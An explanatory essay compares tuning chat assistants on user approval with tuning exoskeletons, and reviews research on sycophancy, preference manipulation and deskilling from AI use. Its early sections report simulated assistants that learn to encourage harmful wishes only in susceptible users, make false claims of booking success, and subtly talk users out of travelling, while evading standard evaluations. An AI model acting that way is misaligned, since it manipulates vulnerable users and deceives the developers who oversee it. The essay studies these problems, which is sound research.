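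A hypothetical example shows how training can produce this behaviour even when only 2% of users are susceptible. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish raises approval from 0.3 to 0.9 among susceptible users but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 among the rest. A model that must treat everyone alike gets the highest average approval, 0.790, by giving good advice. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise the average to 0.802 by encouraging only the susceptible users. Training will favour this change, but a developer watching the average would hardly notice it.

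The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to replace false claims of success with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the results did not differ from the original model's.

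The experiment is good evidence of what this training does when some users reward harm, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible.

Later work with real people supports a milder version of the assumption. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to the four versions. Half discussed policy questions and half got feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test where a simulated user pushed false answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version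 the least respectful and satisfying, and their ratings of the other versions did not differ significantly.

Users' ratings therefore did not distinguish a fairly reliable assistant from one that gave in almost every time. But people may have disliked the accurate assistant's manner rather than its accuracy, and their conversations rarely depended on the kind of facts in the separate test. Naveed and Fain did not train a model on the ratings, so the evidence that training can single out susceptible users still comes from simulation.

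### Whose preferences count?

OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction assumes that a user's later judgement is the better one. That may be true when people tire of flattery, but not when the assistant has changed what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In its model, the score a person gives the system's actions depends on a state $\theta$, which includes the person's beliefs, emotions and preferences, and which the system can alter.

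In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would at first give this a score of −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and would give it +100. If doing nothing scores zero, two periods of conspiracy theories come out as follows:

| Whose preferences count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | $R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_0}(a_1)$ = −100 − 100 | −200 |
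| Bob's at each moment | $R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1)$ = −100 + 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | $R_{\theta_2}(a_0) + R_{\theta_2}(a_1)$ = 100 + 100 | +200 |

The same events can count as a disaster, neutral or a success, depending on the standard. Adding a third period raises the moment-by-moment total to +100, so a system that maximizes that total would convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommendation feeds on engagement resembles using the moment-by-moment standard. Chat assistants are usually trained on something closer to the end standard, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

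Optimizing for the preferences Bob starts with isn't safe either. If he already believes in conspiracies when he first uses the system, it will act to keep him believing in them. Derek, in another example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of success, and each either permits objectionable influence or rules out too much. The most cautious one allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system, which rules out every action in Bob's case.

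Which influence is legitimate can't be determined from the mathematics alone. If the example involved exercise that someone hates at first and later values, instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would describe a good coach. Carroll and colleagues see some hope in the fact that people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, although friends don't usually choose what to say by maximizing a rating.

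### Sycophancy in late 2026

Current models rarely give up easily checked facts when a user disagrees. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions, then had a scripted user push a wrong answer or an opinion three times. With extended reasoning switched off, the models ended up accepting 1.3% of wrong answers on easily checked facts and 29.7% on hard logic puzzles. They endorsed the user's position on personal choices in 77% of conversations.

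The models failed on the puzzles mostly because they lacked the ability to solve them. They gave in 35.5% of the time on puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could. When two of the models used maximum reasoning, neither accepted any wrong answers on these puzzles. Reasoning helped less with personal choices. One model's endorsements fell from 44% to 25%, while the other's stayed at around 90%. Endorsing a choice isn't always wrong, so the 77% endorsement rate is not a failure rate. But it ranged from 38.6% to 99.5% across models, so the same person could get very different advice depending on the model.

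Memory can make chat assistants more sycophantic. OpenAI said in 2025 that this sometimes happened, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and gave five models either the conversations or a summary of the user, like those that memory features store. The models then responded to accounts of personal conflicts. With the summaries, overly agreeable replies rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

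Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 models, using invented users and 3,298 test messages. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, which suggests the models were responding to the profile's match with the user, not just to extra text. An assistant's memories of real users may be sparser or less accurate than these profiles, so the effect in ordinary use could differ.

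### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it can reinforce delusional thinking, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

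OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that policies should apply to the whole industry. According to the company, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

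The events of April 2025 support part of the states' case, since OpenAI said that user ratings had probably contributed to an overly agreeable model. They don't show that the company wanted this result, or that the model's agreeableness caused any particular person's delusion. The 15-minute average is weak evidence for the defence, because it doesn't cover adults and could be that low even if a small group used the product heavily.

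### Where the likeness to exoskeletons fails

An exoskeleton's settings can converge while its wearer learns, but ChatGPT users have to adapt to a product that keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and memory can change how the assistant responds to one person between updates. Stable ratings wouldn't be very reassuring. Williams and colleagues stopped training when approval levelled off, and by then the harmful behaviour had become more extreme.

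The shared updates also affect people who provided no measurements. An exoskeleton is tuned using its wearer's breath measurements, so a bad setting affects only that volunteer. ChatGPT's training pools users' ratings, and the new model goes to everyone, including people who never rate anything or who prefer to be corrected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If 2% of them were susceptible in the way Williams and colleagues assumed, that would be ten million people, though nobody has measured the true share.

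Exoskeleton engineers can check a surrogate for effort against metabolic cost. Chat assistants allow a similar check only for some questions, such as those with a known correct answer. Developers can test for factual errors and train against them, which may be part of why the models in the study by Yang and colleagues held firm on facts. For advice about a quarrel or a career, researchers have to rely on other people's judgement of what the assistant should have said. Those judgements help catch obvious flattery, but they don't measure whether the user's life went better.

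A breath reading also means the same thing before and after a walker learns to use the exoskeleton, but the meaning of a thumbs-up may change as someone uses a chat assistant. A user who starts approving more replies may have learned to ask better questions or may have come to expect agreement, and the training data look the same in both cases. In the cursor games, even the machine that steered people to its own optimum did not change their cost function, so the bar on the screen still measured how well they were doing. But a chat assistant can change what a user considers a good reply, and the developer then trains on approvals that reflect the changed standard.

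Safety limits are harder to write for the same reason. An exoskeleton's torque cap doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the torque. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar limit for training, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its earlier level. To use it, a developer must recognize when a user's belief is false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for someone's account of their marriage. The right to stop also protects chat users less than exoskeleton wearers. A wearer can end a trial that feels wrong, but the people who tried the April update before its release mostly seemed to like it.

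## How people change when they work with AI

Researchers have to test people directly to learn how an AI system has changed them, because approval ratings can't measure that change. They can test how well someone performs with and without the system, and what they believe or want after using it. These measures can move in different directions. Few exoskeleton researchers have tested how people walk once the device comes off, but several groups have run the equivalent test for AI.

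### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop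 is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. The tool seems to add about three percentage points compared with unaided work in the same months, and to subtract about three compared with unaided work before it arrived, though either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided examinations by doctors who were already used to it. A zero-torque baseline can overstate the benefit of an exoskeleton in much the same way.

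The main objection is that other things changed when the AI arrived. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. That would have lowered the detection rate on days with AI too, and the rate on those days was below the level before AI was introduced. A heavy workload combined with a helpful tool would therefore explain the figures about as well as a loss of skill.

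Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the drop. But the reason for the examination was missing from the clinics' records in 37% of cases, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The rate also fell most at the two clinics where it had started highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspects overreliance on the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using a detection tool. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen will miss growths without AI, but could probably start searching again quickly.

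A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes are comparable with the Polish ones:

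| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their average stayed somewhat higher after the AI was removed, but the doctors who usually found fewer polyps did few of the examinations in that phase, and the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors did not find more polyps with AI, and their detection did not fall significantly after it was removed. Their results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, but imprecisely, so the two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish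 doctors did worse without AI because they were still using it on other days, and that this effect fades after the AI is removed.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already detected many adenomas even got better at detecting them without AI, while weaker detectors stayed the same. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, the study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. If AI did cause the Polish drop, a temporary lapse in attention now looks more likely than a lasting loss of skill.

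### Students who practised with a chatbot

Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had the skill, students are still acquiring theirs, so a tool that does the work can stop them from learning it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam on similar problems without help.

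The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, or a tutor running on the same model. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes, and required it to give hints instead of answers. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the chatbot and tutor rows add the estimated effects to the textbook group's average:

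| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Hint tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on exam scores. Practice scores alone would have made both tools look helpful.

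The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but students don't seem to have learned its mistakes. If they had, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. Its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, sharply lowered practice scores but made little difference to its effect on the exam. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they were using the chatbot to avoid the work. A more accurate model would make this problem harder to notice, because it would raise practice scores further.

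Students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A developer who trained either tool on students' ratings would have had no warning.

### Gains that last a week

Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues screened a Stanford collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and identified 52 that could credibly test cause and effect. Many of the 52 studied university students, and most papers in the collection are preprints. These six trials tested people later without AI:

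| Participants | What they did with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 211 US undergraduates | Studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay | Knew more immediately and a week later |
| 58 US high school students | Studied neuroscience with an interactive textbook | Scored higher immediately and 3 to 7 days later |
| 770 Taiwanese high school students | Practised programming for five months in an order fitted to each student | Scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than with a fixed order |
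| 6,997 US students in grades 6 to 8 | Received hints and explanations in mathematics | No overall gain on a delayed test |
| 22 programmers at a US university | Wrote programs with an AI assistant | No gain over working with a human partner, about a week later |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | Prepared a presentation | Scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later |

How people use AI may explain some of these differences. In the trial with 211 undergraduates, the gains lasted better for students who mainly asked for explanations than for those who mainly had the AI draft their essay. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The Brazilian students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they may have remembered less because they studied less.

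The Taiwanese trial most closely resembles tuning an exoskeleton, because every student had the same AI tutor and only the order of the problems differed. This design isolates the effect of fitting practice to the person, which few exoskeleton studies have done. Students whose problem order was personalized did modestly better on an exam they took without help.

Data from ordinary use suggest that chatbots harm learning. One analysis covered 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on practice problems that they could easily type into a chatbot. In supervised tests, their odds of solving such problems fell by about 25% relative to problems that relied on graphs. The researchers couldn't see who had used a chatbot, but a general decline in mathematics is an unlikely explanation because it would probably have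 affected both kinds of problem similarly.

Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether learning gains from AI last long term. They also found that students often enjoyed AI tools that taught them nothing extra. In a trial with 344 English teenagers, those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who only used a chatbot, yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

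### Withdrawing help as skill grows

Robots that train movement can prevent slacking by reducing their help as the person improves. Similar ideas have had mixed results with AI. In a trial with 105 university students in Spain, an algorithm decided when each student in one group could use a chatbot during reading tasks. This group later scored higher than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. As with the hint tutor in Turkey, limiting the help seems to have prevented harm without adding any learning.

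Two other trials favoured giving help immediately. Among 199 US college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those who first had to work through hints. Among 334 university students in Germany who studied economics for 25 minutes, those who could use a chatbot from the start did better than those who had to wait ten minutes. In a third trial, making 97 US graduate students attempt a task before they could see the AI's suggestions had no significant effect on what they learned.

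The comparison with robots probably fails because a chatbot can give two kinds of help. A robot's push mostly replaces effort that the person needs to practise. A chatbot that solves a problem does the same, but one that explains an idea supplies knowledge that the student might not have found by trying harder. Withholding solutions therefore makes more sense than withholding explanations. Students can also switch to another chatbot if the first refuses to help, which a patient in a training robot can't do.

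None of these trials closely matches assist-as-needed control, which would require the system to measure each student's unaided skill regularly and reduce its help over weeks as the skill grew. Walker and colleagues describe no trial that did this.

### Learning a machine's bias

People can also pick up an AI system's errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

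The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a three-point bias added, its own bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. This is the best strategy if the labels contain no other pattern, because always choosing the more common label is right 53% of the time, while guessing at random is right about 50%.

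Fifty new people then judged faces alongside the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the experiment, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so their own judgement had shifted and they weren't just copying. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. When the researchers described the network as a person, the figure reached only 55.3%, so part of the effect came from how people regard AI.

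The same process can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After 30 trials with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, their own bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects relative to people's starting performance, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

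These changes in belief can extend to social judgements. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, people were more likely to pick a white man when asked who looked most like a financial manager.

The face experiment is strong evidence that bias can pass from people to a machine and on to other people. It is weaker evidence of a runaway loop, because the researchers did not retrain the network on the newly biased answers. Each further round could add less bias than the one before, until the bias levels off.

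### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

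People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned. Heavy use may have harmed them, but lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more often. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not randomize how much people used it. Every group also had a chatbot, so comparing the groups can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

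One trial in Walker and colleagues' review did include a comparison group without the AI. It gave some of 486 US undergraduates a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks. Users felt less lonely and more connected than students who received only the usual care, but their depression and anxiety did not improve significantly. An app designed for well-being may have very different effects from an assistant trained on approval. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues as finding that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to repair a conflict, and can increase their trust in the AI and dependence on it.

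### If the tool is always available

Losing unaided skill may not matter if people never have to work unaided. Few people mind being slow at long division when they have a calculator, and a patient cares whether the examination finds a growth, not whether the doctor or the software noticed it first. On this view, the right measure is average performance across all occasions, including those when the tool is missing.

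The colonoscopy figures show what that average depends on. Suppose that AI really did lower the doctors' unaided rate from 28.4 to 22.4%, and that it adds 8.1 points when it is on, the average gain in a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If doctors have the tool for a share $p$ of examinations, patients are better off than before when:

$$22.4 + 8.1p > 28.4$$

This requires $p$ to be above about 74%. A clinic that uses AI every day would find more adenomas than before it bought the tool, while one that uses it every other day would find fewer. At the 25.3% detection rate that the Polish doctors actually achieved with AI, patients would be worse off even if the doctors always used it.

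People have more reason to keep their unaided skills when they have to catch the tool's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues compare this with flying, where the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could cope when it failed. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, warns that a biased system could repeat its errors on a massive scale if nobody supervised it properly. Supervision arguably becomes less valuable as systems improve, and GPT-4's error rate in the Turkish trial is a poor guide to current models, which are far better at mathematics. But the remaining errors will tend to be on harder problems, where spotting them takes more skill.

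Students may also need a skill for more than the task itself. Someone who hasn't learned algebra will struggle to follow calculus, even with a perfect algebra tool, and may not know what to ask the tool. An experienced doctor who gets slightly worse at one kind of search loses less than a student who never learns the basics.

Constant access to an AI doesn't prevent it from changing what people believe. People in the face experiment became more biased while the network was available, and more access would have given them more practice at making biased judgments. Someone who comes to see white men as the natural financial managers will also bring that view to a job interview where nobody is using AI.
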